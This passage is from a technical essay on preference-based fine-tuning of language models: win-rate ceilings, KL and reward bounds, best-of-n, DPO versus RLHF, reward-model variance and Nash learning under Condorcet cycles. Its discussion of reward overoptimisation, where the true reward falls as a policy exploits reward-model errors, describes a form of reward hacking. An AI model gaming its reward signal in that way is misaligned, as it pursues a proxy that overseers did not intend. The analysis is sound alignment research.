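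The closest published result is in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). The proof compares the policy that draws from the top 1/M of responses, which reaches this limit, with other policies under the same M-fold cap. The result covers deterministic rewards. The mixture proof extends it to stochastic preferences, and the set argument does the same for the KL formulas of Gui and colleagues, but neither extension has been peer reviewed.

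Which policy is better depends on the kind of budget. Best-of-n never raises a probability more than n-fold, so it stays within a cap of M = n, but at n = 16 it wins 94.1% of the time, while drawing from the top sixteenth wins 96.9%. Under a KL budget, best-of-n is better. Drawing from the top 1/M has a KL divergence of K = log M and hence a shortfall of 0.50 · e^(−K), roughly a third more than the shortfall of about 0.37 · e^(−K) for best-of-n at the same divergence. Developers who care about computation may still prefer drawing from the top 1/M. Drawing until a response reaches the top 1/M takes M draws on average, and for large M it loses only about half as often as best-of-n with the same number of draws.

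A cap on M also protects against errors in the reward model. Sriraman and Block measure these errors by ε, the average disagreement between the reward model and the true ranking on two random baseline responses. A policy under the M-fold cap can make such errors at most M times as frequent. If the reward model picks the top 1/M, the true win rate is therefore at least

1 − 1/(2M) − Mε.

With ε = 0.02, the best choice is M = 5, which guarantees a win rate of 0.80. A larger M would raise the win rate under the reward model's ranking but lower the guaranteed win rate under the true ranking. The guarantee is for the worst case, and with ε = 0.25 it is useless at any M.

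### Which limit matters when

The reward model in the A, B, C example ranks C first, B second and A third. Best-of-n returns C if any draw is C, and it returns A only if all n draws are A, so its win rate is 0.71 − 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ − 0.1 × 0.5ⁿ.

| n | n/(n + 1) | Win rate if raters always follow the majority | Win rate with the original preferences | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.557 | 0.14 |
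| 4 | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.622 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.893 | 0.704 | 1.47 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 0.900 | 0.710 | 1.61 |

As n grows, the best-of-n win rate approaches 0.71, not 1. The divergence approaches log 5, or 1.61 nats, because C becomes five times as likely as it was. If the reward model wrongly ranked B first, the win rate would approach B's score of 0.51.

With an ideal ranking, a model could reach the ceiling, a win rate of 0.71, after moving only 0.28 nats from the baseline. The KL limit is lower than the ceiling only for budgets smaller than this. The actual policy stays below both limits until it reaches the ceiling at 1.61 nats. It must move that far because reaching the ceiling requires always giving C, which the baseline gives only 20% of the time.

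The two losses are easier to separate if raters follow a common ranking in 80% of comparisons and go against it in the other 20%, whatever the pair. A response of rank u then has a score of 0.2 + 0.6u, and the ceiling is 0.8. Best-of-n has a win rate of 0.2 + 0.6 · n/(n + 1), which is 0.68 for n = 4 and 0.79 for n = 64. The win rate falls short of one by 0.20 because of the raters' randomness and by about 0.6 · e^(−(K+1)) because of the limited movement from the baseline. Under the best policy, the two losses are equal at only 0.17 nats, and the second falls to 0.08 at 1 nat and 0.01 at 3 nats.

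The KL limit matters most at the start of training or under a heavy penalty. After a nat or two of divergence, the ceiling is the lower limit unless it is very close to one. Long answers can easily exceed that much divergence because it adds up over their tokens. An average of 0.02 nats per token comes to 4 nats over 200 tokens, where the KL limit on the win rate is 0.993. A model that has moved that far and still wins only 70% of comparisons is well below the KL limit. It may have reached the ceiling, or it may have changed in ways that raters don't care about.

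That second possibility is a reason not to read too much into a KL figure. Gui and colleagues note that policies at the same divergence can behave very differently, and in their experiments the estimated KL divergence did not reflect large changes in response length. The formulas also hold only if the model moves away from the baseline in a particular way. Ordinary RLHF tilts the baseline by reward, but tilting by the average preference score gives the highest plain win rate for a given divergence.

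### Reward grows with the square root

Many studies plot average reward instead of the win rate, and reward has a different relation to KL divergence. Mroueh proves that if the baseline's rewards are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, meaning roughly that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

E_π[r] − E_π_ref[r] ≤ σ · √(2K).

The proof starts from a general inequality in which the gain in reward is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Setting t to √(2K)/σ minimizes this and gives the bound. The bound depends only on the baseline's rewards and the distance moved, so no algorithm can exceed it under these assumptions. If high rewards are more common under the baseline than assumed, the limit is looser and can include a term proportional to K. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) restates the square-root limit for the true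 reward and extends the analysis to a softened best-of-n that selects with an imperfect reward model.

The same inequality applies to win rates, with the average preference score in place of the reward. By the set argument, scores are never more spread out than uniform ranks, for which σ² is 1/12, so the win rate is at most 0.5 + √(K/6). For K = 0.01 this gives 0.541, so a hundredth of a nat can raise the win rate by about four percentage points. At K = 1.5 the bound reaches one and no longer limits the win rate, and the exponential formula is more useful well before that point.

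Going from 2 to 4 nats raises the limit on the reward gain from 2σ to 2.8σ, but it raises the limit on the win rate only from 0.950 to 0.993. Average reward can therefore keep rising long after the win rate has little room left to improve.

Mroueh offers the square-root bound as an explanation for earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues. They found that the reward model's score rose roughly with the square root of KL divergence, under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. The "gold" reward, which stood in for true human preference, rose at first and later fell. Mroueh explains the fall by assuming that the reward model increasingly overestimates the gold reward as the policy moves away from the baseline.

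### When preference data are limited too

How far a policy should move must then depend on how much data trained the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, put both quantities into one bound. If D is the number of comparisons in the training data, the gain in average reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pD)}).

The same upper bound holds for deterministic choices and for noisy Bradley-Terry choices. The noise affects only how close a method is guaranteed to get to the bound.

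Their model has a large pool of responses with independent, normally distributed rewards, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The K in the bound comes from the argument in the previous section, and the other term comes from counting responses. D comparisons involve at most 2D responses, of which about 2pD suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about any other response. A policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pD, and the highest of m normal rewards exceeds the mean by at most about σ · √(2 log m). With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the gain is at most about 3.9σ. With ten times as many comparisons, the limit is about 4.5σ.

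Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the budget K at the same rate as log(pD). A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks optimising the reward model's mistakes. They also construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the bound.

They tested the prediction using a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and they trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. For each amount of data D, they recorded the highest gold reward (the score from the 70-billion-parameter model) that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest model without noise, a curve in √(log D) explained 99.2% of the variation in that reward, compared with 80.3% for √D and 57.1% for D.

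A curve in log D explained 99.0%, however, so the quality of fit hardly distinguishes it from √(log D). The two curves have nearly the same shape over the range tested, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the larger models without noise, √(log D) fitted better by a statistically significant margin. For the smallest model with noisy labels, log D fitted marginally better. The evidence that growth is much slower than √D seems strong, but the exact form is less certain.

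The assumptions matter more for the theory than for how well the square-root curve fits the experiments. The theory treats rewards as independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. In practice, developers train reward models to generalise to responses nobody has compared, and the parameter p represents this only crudely. The theory also assumes that developers choose pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, so it doesn't cover data collection that concentrates on promising responses. The curve still fitted even though the gold rewards in the experiments were visibly skewed rather than normal. Aouad and colleagues leave to future work any tests with human preferences or with policies that developers actually train.

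## How much of the possible gain does each training method reach?

The win-rate ceiling and the KL limit apply to every policy, however developers train it. A training method can fall short of them because its ideal solution, the policy it would produce with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, has a lower win rate, or because real training doesn't reach that solution. Supervised training on preferred responses easily comes close to its ideal solution, but that policy's win rate is modest. RLHF often fails to reach its ideal solution, even though that solution has a much higher win rate than the one for supervised training.

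### Training on the winners

The simplest use of preference data is to discard the losing response in each pair and fine-tune the model on the winning one. Suppose developers draw both responses from the baseline. A response y is the first draw with probability π_ref(y | x), and it then wins with probability s(x, y), its average preference score. It is just as likely to be the second draw and win. A model that copies the winners perfectly therefore gives y with probability

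π_win(y | x) = 2 · s(x, y) · π_ref(y | x).

A response that wins half of its comparisons keeps its old probability, and one that always wins becomes twice as likely. To get the new model's win rate, we multiply each of these probabilities by the response's score and add up the results. The sum is 2 · E[s²], where E averages over the baseline's responses. The scores average 0.5, so E[s²] equals their variance plus 0.25, and

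P(π_win ≻ π_ref) = 0.5 + 2 · Var(s).

Zhang and Ranganath prove this in Theorem 5.1, averaging the variance over prompts. If raters like all of the baseline's responses equally, the variance is zero and training on the winners gains nothing.

In the A, B, C example, the scores are 0.41, 0.51 and 0.71, and their variance is 0.0129. Training on the winners changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28, which gives a win rate of 0.53 against a ceiling of 0.71. If raters always follow the majority, the variance is 0.07 and the win rate is 0.64, against a ceiling of 0.90. Even with unlimited data, training on the winners therefore achieves about an eighth of the possible gain with the original preferences and about a third with deterministic ones.

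### Why one round can't win more than two thirds

Zhang and Ranganath prove that the variance is below 0.25, and hence the win rate below one, whenever the baseline has at least three responses. A much lower limit follows from a small tournament. Draw three responses from the baseline and hold one vote on each of the three pairs. The probability that a particular response wins both of its votes is E[s²], because each opponent is a fresh draw from the baseline. At most one of the three responses can win both of its votes, so three times E[s²] can't exceed 1. It follows that

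E[s²] ≤ 1/3, Var(s) ≤ 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and the win rate is at most 2/3.

The tournament also explains any shortfall from two thirds. If no response wins both of its votes, the three votes form a circle, so

win rate = (2/3) · (1 − probability of a circle).

Such circles can arise by chance even when majority preferences are transitive. If raters choose by coin toss, two of the eight possible outcomes are circles, and the formula gives the correct win rate of 0.5. With the original preferences in the A, B, C example, 21% of tournaments end in a circle. If preferences are deterministic and transitive and no responses repeat, circles never happen and the win rate is exactly two thirds. Zhang and Ranganath point out that training on the winners is then the same as best-of-2.

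Developers can repeat the procedure by drawing new pairs from the trained model. In the deterministic case, each round doubles the n in best-of-n, so two rounds match best-of-4 and three match best-of-8, which wins 89% of comparisons with the original baseline. Noisy votes slow progress much more. In the A, B, C example, three rounds with the original preferences raise the win rate to only 59%.

### Stricter filters

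Keeping the winner of each pair is one way to filter training data, and Theorem 5.2 in the same paper covers any other. Let F(y) be the probability that a filter keeps y, averaged over the opponents and votes that y might meet. The filtered data contain y in proportion to π_ref(y) · F(y), so a model that copies them has the win rate

0.5 + Cov(F, s) / E[F].

The covariance measures how closely the filter matches the preference scores, and E[F] is the share of responses the filter keeps. For the rule that keeps winners, F equals s and E[F] is 0.5, so the formula gives Theorem 5.1. The table applies the formula to the A, B, C example with the original preferences.

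| What developers keep | Share of responses kept | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The winner of a single vote | 50% | 0.526 |
| The winner by majority verdict | 50% | 0.557 |
| Responses that win two votes, against separate opponents | 26% | 0.555 |
| Responses that win ten such votes | 0.7% | 0.697 |
| Only C | 20% | 0.710 |

Removing noise from the votes raises the win rate, whether with a panel, repeated votes or a reward model that ranks responses consistently. Keeping fewer responses isn't enough on its own. Discarding half of the kept responses at random halves both the covariance and E[F], and the win rate stays the same. The method in the last row reaches the ceiling while keeping far more data than the ten-vote rule, but developers can use it only if they already know that C is best.

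Zhang and Ranganath suggest that their formula could explain why some methods do well by generating many varied responses and training on a small selection of them, but they did not test this. The formula does give a reason to collect pairs of responses that differ in quality, because a filter has no better responses to select when the baseline's responses all score about 0.5.

### What a direct objective can reach

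Training on the winners multiplies each response's probability by at most two. Maximising the win rate with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies it by a factor proportional to e^(s/β), which has no such limit. In the A, B, C example, training on the winners multiplies the ratio of C's probability to A's by 1.7, while the penalised objective with β = 0.1 multiplies it by 20.

As β shrinks, the win rate of the ideal solution approaches the highest score among the responses that the baseline can give. To see this, take any group of responses with total baseline probability a and average score S. A policy that draws only from this group has a win rate of S and a KL divergence of log(1/a), so its value under the objective is S − β · log(1/a). The best policy has at least this value. Its own penalty can't be negative, so its win rate must be at least

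S − β · log(1/a).

This guarantee approaches S as β goes to zero, and we can choose the group that contains only the top-scoring responses. For long answers, a larger group gives a more useful guarantee. With a perfect ranking, for example, the top 1% of responses have an average score of 0.995, so a penalty of β = 0.01 guarantees a win rate of at least 0.949.

Zhang and Ranganath list two properties that a training objective should have. *Win rate-consistency* means that the objective's best solution has the highest possible win rate, and *win rate-correspondence* means that any improvement in the objective raises the win rate. The win rate itself trivially has both properties. Adding a KL penalty weakens them, since the objective can then improve through a smaller divergence instead of a higher win rate. Training on the winning responses has neither property.

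RLHF maximises average reward, and whether this also maximises win rate depends on whether the Bradley-Terry assumption holds. If it does, a response with a higher reward has a better chance against every opponent, so the response with the highest reward also has the highest win rate. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, in this case, maximising any increasing function of the preference probability without a penalty leads to the same solution, whichever opponent developers choose.

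Maximising average log-odds amounts to maximising average reward when Bradley-Terry holds, but it can pick the wrong response when Bradley-Terry fails. Suppose y beats every baseline response with probability 0.7, while z beats half of them with probability 0.999 and the rest with probability 0.35. Then z has the higher average log-odds, but y has the higher average win rate.

| Response | Win rate | Average log-odds |
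|---|---|---|
| y | 0.700 | 0.85 |
| z | 0.675 | 3.14 |

Although y wins more often, z has a much higher average log-odds because near-certain wins raise the average so much. No set of rewards could produce these preferences, because y's equal record against both halves implies that the halves are equally good, while z's record implies that they are very different in quality.

Standard RLHF has some protection against this error, because it fits a reward model instead of averaging true log-odds. Suppose the data are plentiful pairs from the baseline and the reward model can give each response any reward. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for every response y,

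Σ_y' π_ref(y' | x) · σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')) = s(x, y).

The fitted rewards therefore reproduce each response's average preference score, even if they get individual pairs wrong. The left-hand side increases with r(x, y), so responses with higher scores get higher rewards, and y would rank above z. This guarantee no longer holds if the pairs come from another model, because the rewards then rank responses by how well they do against that model's output.

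### A lower DPO loss can mean fewer wins

DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF, but during training a model's loss can improve while its win rate falls, because the loss depends only on the responses in the labelled pairs. Suppose the baseline gives two responses with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and 80% of raters prefer the more common one. A model that gives them with probabilities 0.08 and 0.02 has a lower loss on that pair than the baseline (0.51 against 0.69, with β = 1). If the other 90% of its output is a response that loses every comparison with those two, the model wins about 6% of comparisons with the baseline.

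Sampling new pairs from the model during training removes this blind spot but doesn't fully fix the loss. Zhang and Ranganath give an example with three responses, a, b and c. Raters prefer a to b with probability 0.9 and b to c with probability 0.6, and these preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

| | Probabilities of a, b, c | DPO loss | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
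| Model P | 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Model Q | 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Model P has a lower loss than Q, but also a lower win rate and a larger divergence. DPO treats the change in a model's probabilities as a prediction about raters. Q has moved so much probability away from c that it implies a 97% preference for b over c, while P implies 15%. The true figure is 60%, and P's loss is lower because the loss penalizes Q's overconfidence more than P's reversed ranking. Moving probability from c to b still raises the win rate.

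The loss can also fall sharply while the model still ranks a pair wrongly. Suppose the baseline gives the preferred response with probability one in a million and the other with probability one in a thousand. With β = 1, making the preferred response ten times as likely cuts the loss on this pair from 0.69 to 0.10, but the model still gives the other response a hundred times as often. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports that DPO rarely reversed a wrong ranking. After an adjustment for length, four open preference-trained models gave the preferred response the higher probability on only 53% or 54% of pairs from one dataset. Perfect optimisation would typically have reached between 73% and 98%, depending on the model.

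A low ranking accuracy doesn't prove that a model's win rate is low. The two rose together early in training, but went in opposite directions once the model had moved far from the baseline. Developers who use DPO therefore have good reason to measure win rates on sampled responses when choosing which version of a model to keep.

### When RLHF and DPO differ even in theory

DPO and RLHF share an ideal solution only if the models are flexible enough to represent it. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analyze what happens when they are not in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They assume the Bradley-Terry model and judge a policy by its true average reward minus the KL penalty, so their results apply to win rates only indirectly.

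If the policy is too limited to represent the ideal solution but the reward model is accurate, RLHF still finds the best policy available, while DPO can end up with a worse one. DPO does better if only the reward model is too limited. If the policy and reward model have the same limitations, RLHF and DPO do equally well, and online DPO, which collects new pairs from the model as it trains, can beat both.

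Shi and colleagues consider an accurate reward model with a limited policy the more realistic case. They also argue that DPO needs more data than a separate reward model. In an artificial task with two-token responses, where only k of d features matter to the reward for the first token, a separate reward model needs on the order of k · log d comparisons, while DPO needs on the order of d. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, that is roughly 92 comparisons against 10,000, ignoring constants. DPO has to learn more because a policy's probability for the first token depends on everything that could follow it, which mixes a simple reward with the baseline model's probabilities.

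Shi and colleagues' experiments used a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters and 1,000 to 9,000 labelled pairs about safety and quality. Separate reward models did better than the rewards implied by DPO when data were scarce. They acknowledge the small scale as a limitation. A task built to have few relevant features also favours a method that can exploit that sparsity.

### Expected and observed win rates

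In theory, then, RLHF should do somewhat better than DPO and much better than training on the winners. Zhang and Ranganath tested this with Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used two datasets, the OpenAssistant conversations and Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. For each dataset, they first fine-tuned the model on all the responses, preferred or not, as a baseline.

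To know the true preferences exactly, they replaced the human raters with a judge model. They trained another copy of Pythia-2.8b to pick the better of two responses to a prompt, and averaged its answers over both orders of the responses. They made its preferences more decisive by multiplying the log-odds by five, which turns a 60% preference into an 88% one. They used this judge to relabel the training data and to decide the final comparisons on 100 test prompts.

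Zhang and Ranganath knew the preferences, so they could estimate the win rate of each method's ideal solution and compare it with the win rate after actual training. Training on the winners and DPO with a strong penalty both roughly matched the estimates. DPO with a weak penalty fell short of its estimate, and RLHF fell far short.

The reward model agreed with the judge on about 82% of pairs. Its errors do not seem to explain the shortfall, because the results got worse when Zhang and Ranganath replaced it with the judge's own log-odds. They then tested nine objectives that differed in what they maximised (the win rate, the average log-odds or the average logarithm of the win probability) and in how they estimated preferences. With four penalty weights and two datasets, this made 72 settings. The table gives win rates over the baseline, in per cent, for some of them.

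| Data | What training maximised | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fitted reward (standard RLHF) | 70.5 | 63.9 | 69.4 | 54.6 |
| Anthropic | Log-odds from the judge | 42.0 | 55.1 | 50.3 | 48.6 |
| Anthropic | Win rate, estimated preferences | 69.9 | 69.9 | 65.9 | 43.2 |
| Anthropic | Win rate from the judge | 65.3 | 66.4 | 68.4 | 45.1 |
| OpenAssistant | Fitted reward (standard RLHF) | 62.1 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 58.5 |
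| OpenAssistant | Log-odds from the judge | 49.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 46.2 |
| OpenAssistant | Win rate, estimated preferences | 56.7 | 54.2 | 64.9 | 53.6 |
| OpenAssistant | Win rate from the judge | 52.1 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 52.3 |

Standard RLHF won at most 70.5% of comparisons on the Anthropic data and 66.7% on OpenAssistant. One round of training on the winners could reach 66.7% if preferences were deterministic and transitive, so RLHF gained little from its more powerful objective. With a perfect ranking, the ideal solution for the plain win rate would win 90% of comparisons at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 0.01.

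A policy that perfectly maximised the judge's win rate minus a KL penalty would win at least 50% of comparisons with the baseline on average, but training on this objective produced a win rate of 45.1% on the Anthropic data at β = 1. Altogether, 19 of the 72 settings ended below 50%. With perfect optimisation, the win rate should also rise steadily as β decreases, but it did not in these results.

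### Optimisation as the bottleneck

Zhang and Ranganath conclude that optimising the objective well matters more than which objective is chosen. Across all settings, models with a lower training loss tended to have a higher win rate (p ≈ 0.00008). The win rate had no statistically significant relation to the method of estimating preferences, β, or the function of the win probability.

I would put less weight on that correlation than on a simpler comparison in the paper's appendix.

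RLHF usually drops the baseline's average reward from its objective, because this term is a constant and doesn't affect which policy is best. Zhang and Ranganath kept the term and estimated it from single samples, which only added noise to training. On the Anthropic data at β = 0.001, the win rate was 51.8% with the term and 70.5% without it. On OpenAssistant at β = 0.1, the win rate was 73.1% with the term, the highest in the paper, and 66.7% without it. Two objectives with the same ideal solution differed by up to 19 points, a larger difference than most changes of objective produced.

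The correlation has several weaknesses. Losses for different objectives and penalties are on different scales, so pooling them is questionable, and Zhang and Ranganath were surprised that a common trend appeared. A lack of statistical significance doesn't show that β is unimportant, especially if its effect isn't steadily upward or downward. Zhang and Ranganath tried three learning rates for PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm, on OpenAssistant and chose one to use throughout, so some of the "optimisation difficulty" may come from not tuning PPO for each setting.

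The experiment also doesn't measure how people would have voted. The judge matched held-out labels only 68.8% of the time, and its sharpened preferences were probably much more decisive than those of human raters. Zhang and Ranganath did not report the win-rate ceiling for their baselines, so the share of the possible gain that RLHF reached is unknown. A larger model with carefully tuned training might come much closer to its ideal solution. The experiment does show that a model can have a low win rate after RLHF without having reached a ceiling.

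### An accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

One cause of poor optimisation lies in the reward model. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO sample responses and make those with above-average rewards more likely. In the simplest case, where each response has its own adjustable parameter, that parameter changes at a rate of

π(y | x) · (r(x, y) − average reward),

leaving out the KL penalty. If the reward model gives almost the same reward to everything the model is likely to write, all of these differences are close to zero and training barely moves. The ranking may still be perfect.

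Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the training time needed for a given gain in reward grows at least as fast as the variance of the rewards to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth multiplies this minimum time by ten. They also prove that, for any starting policy, training is arbitrarily slow with some perfectly accurate reward model and fast with some almost entirely inaccurate one. Both results assume exact gradients, and the proof of the second uses the simplified policy above.

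Their main experiment again used Pythia-2.8b, with a high-quality reward model in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and built another that ranked every pair correctly but compressed the differences between rewards. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they trained the policy for six epochs (passes through the prompts).

The compressed reward model had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five ordinary ones, and raised the true reward much more slowly. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the inaccurate reward models worked better than training on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the inaccurate models and sometimes fell.

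After one epoch, the variance correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.83. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain, partly because the group included the deliberately compressed model. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94, though all of these correlations come from only six reward models.

If training tilts the baseline slightly towards higher rewards, the win rate at first rises at a rate of Cov(r, s), the covariance between rewards r and average preference scores s. This covariance is the correlation between the two multiplied by the standard deviation of each, so it can be small because the reward model ranks responses badly or because it gives them nearly equal rewards. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so compressing the rewards without changing their order doesn't affect it.

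Step size may explain some of the effect. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) notes that RLOO, the policy-gradient method that Razin and colleagues used in their main experiments, doesn't normalise the differences between rewards for the same prompt. A reward model with a wider spread therefore acts like a higher learning rate. Developers could presumably recover part of the lost speed by tuning the learning rate for each reward model. However, Razin and colleagues found similar results with GRPO, another policy-gradient method, when they compared public reward models across several language models. The best reward model depended on the language model, since a reward model can separate one model's typical responses well and another's poorly.

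Razin and colleagues measured reward rather than wins. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) came closer to measuring the win rate by having a GPT model compare the trained policies with their starting points. It tested how well different versions of ranking accuracy predict the results of training, and found similar patterns for win rate and true reward. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark for reward models, correlated negatively with the policy's improvement. Accuracy on prompts close to those used in training predicted improvement better.

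## Can one model beat every opponent?

A win rate over the supervised baseline measures success against one known opponent. Users can compare a model with many others, including models that developers trained specifically to beat it. A policy's guaranteed win rate is its lowest win rate against any opponent,

min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

This number can't exceed 0.5, because an opponent can copy π and win half of the comparisons. So no model can win every comparison against every opponent, though it may be possible against a fixed baseline.

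Some policy guarantees a win rate of at least 0.5 against every opponent. With finitely many responses, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a player who commits to a mixture of responses first can do as well as one who chooses after seeing the opponent's mixture. The player who chooses second can win half the time by copying the opponent, so the player who chooses first can secure half too. A policy with this guarantee is called a Nash policy, and Munos and colleagues named the attempt to train one "Nash learning from human feedback".

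### When a single answer is enough

The simplest Nash policy always gives the same response. This requires a Condorcet winning response, which a majority of raters prefers to every other response in pairwise comparisons. In the A, B, C example, C is such a response because 80% of raters prefer it to A and 70% prefer it to B.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient when no pair of responses is tied. If a majority prefers y' to y, a policy that always gives y loses more than half the time to one that always gives y'. If y is a Condorcet winning response, always giving y is the only Nash policy. Any other policy sometimes gives a response that usually loses to y, so it wins less than half of its comparisons with y.

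Under the Bradley-Terry model, one response beats every other unless several share the highest reward. A higher reward raises the chance of winning against any opponent, so the response with the highest reward is also the best reply to every opponent (Zhang and Ranganath, Proposition 4.1).

A Condorcet winning response is not always the best reply to every opponent. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which y₄ beats y₁, y₂ and y₃ with probabilities 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. Against an opponent that always gives y₁, the best reply is y₃, which wins with probability 0.54. No reward model could produce these preferences, because y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁.

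Even under Bradley-Terry, the best response may beat the second-best only slightly more than half the time. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0, the first beats the second 52% of the time and the third 88%.

### Three answers in a circle

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a Condorcet cycle with the question "What's the best way to spend a Sunday?" The possible answers are to go outdoors, read a book or watch television. Suppose 35% of people rank them in that order, 25% rank reading first, then television, then going outdoors, and 40% rank television first, then going outdoors, then reading.

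Each person has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Going outdoors beats reading with probability 0.75, reading beats television with probability 0.60, and television beats going outdoors with probability 0.65. The table gives the win rates of five policies.

| Policy | Against outdoors | Against reading | Against television | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
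| Always outdoors | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Always reading | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Always television | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Each a third of the time | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Outdoors 20%, reading 30%, television 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Every answer loses to one of the others, and only the last policy guarantees half. Its probabilities depend on the margin by which each majority exceeds one half, which is 0.25 for outdoors over reading, 0.10 for reading over television and 0.15 for television over outdoors. In a cycle of three, the Nash policy gives each answer with probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Television gets the largest share because the margin between outdoors and reading is the largest.

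When the opponent is known, a less safe policy can win more often than the Nash policy. The Nash policy wins exactly half of its comparisons with any baseline that gives only these three answers. If the baseline always recommends reading, a policy that always recommends going outdoors wins 75% of the time. An evaluator who measured only the win rate over that baseline would conclude that the Nash policy was no better than the baseline.

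The mixture helps more when the majorities are larger. If each answer beat the next with probability 0.51, any single answer would already guarantee a win rate of 0.49.

### Training towards a Nash policy

Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability that raters prefer one response to another. The policy then trains against a copy of itself. Developers usually penalise both copies for moving away from the baseline, which makes training more stable but removes the guarantee of a win rate of at least 0.5 against any opponent, as *COMAL* points out.

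Suppose there are two responses, y and z, and 70% of raters prefer y. The baseline gives y only 10% of the time. With a penalty of weight τ, the Nash policy of the penalised game satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π) / τ),

and the same holds for z. Giving y instead of z raises the chance of winning by 0.2 against either response, so with τ = 0.1 the odds of giving y rise by a factor of e², or 7.4. The policy then gives y 45% of the time and loses 61% of its comparisons with an opponent that always gives y.

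*COMAL* addresses this by solving the penalised game, making the solution the new reference policy and repeating. In this example, the policy gives y 86% of the time after two rounds. After three, it gives y 98% of the time and has a guaranteed win rate of 0.496. Some earlier self-play methods converge only if developers average the policies from all rounds, which would mean storing many versions of a large model.

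The convergence theorem assumes that some Nash policy gives positive probability to every response that the initial model can give. This assumption fails whenever there is a Condorcet winning response and no ties. It fails in the example with y and z, although the method still works there. It probably also fails for real models, which can produce plenty of text that nobody would choose.

In experiments, the method won at least 60.2% of comparisons against each alternative training method with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and at least 56.8% with Qwen2.5-7B. A preference model judged the comparisons in place of people. These wins over existing methods are encouraging, but testing the guarantee would require opponents trained to find the policy's weaknesses.

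### How often should we expect cycles?

Liu and colleagues count a reward model as representing preferences if, in every pair of responses, it gives the higher reward to the one the majority prefers, even if the rewards don't reproduce the preference probabilities. Without ties, such rewards exist if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. A cycle would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Without a cycle, the majority preferences form a ranking, and the rewards can follow it.

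We only need to look for cycles of three responses. In a longer cycle, compare the first response with the third. If the majority prefers the first, we can drop the second and get a shorter cycle. If the majority prefers the third, the first three responses already form a cycle.

Liu and colleagues estimate how common cycles are by assuming that m labellers each rank n responses independently and at random, and that the majority decides each pair. With three labellers, three responses and all rankings equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or 5.6%.

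Larger sets of responses are more likely to contain a cycle because they contain more groups of three. If we divide n responses into separate groups of three, each group independently has a 1-in-18 chance of forming a cycle. The chance of having no cycles is therefore at most (17/18)^(n/3) when n is a multiple of three. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any panel of at least three, the chance of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as n grows.

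The result also covers rankings that favour some responses. In the Luce model, each response has a positive weight. A labeller picks a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next in the same way from those that remain, and so on. The exponential result still holds if the weights stay between two fixed positive numbers as n grows.

A Condorcet winning response can exist alongside cycles among the other responses, so its disappearance is a separate question. Under the same assumptions, the chance that one exists shrinks roughly as

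n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

leaving out logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. With three labellers this is 1/√n, and with large panels it is close to 1/n.

The exponent comes from counting the rivals ranked above a response. With three labellers, a response beats every rival if none ranks above it on two of the three lists. Suppose about X rivals rank above it on each list. Two lists then share about X²/n of these rivals, so X can't be much larger than √n. A random response ranks in roughly the top √n of one list with probability about 1/√n, and of all three with probability about n^(−3/2). Multiplying by the n possible winners gives a probability of about 1/√n that some response wins.

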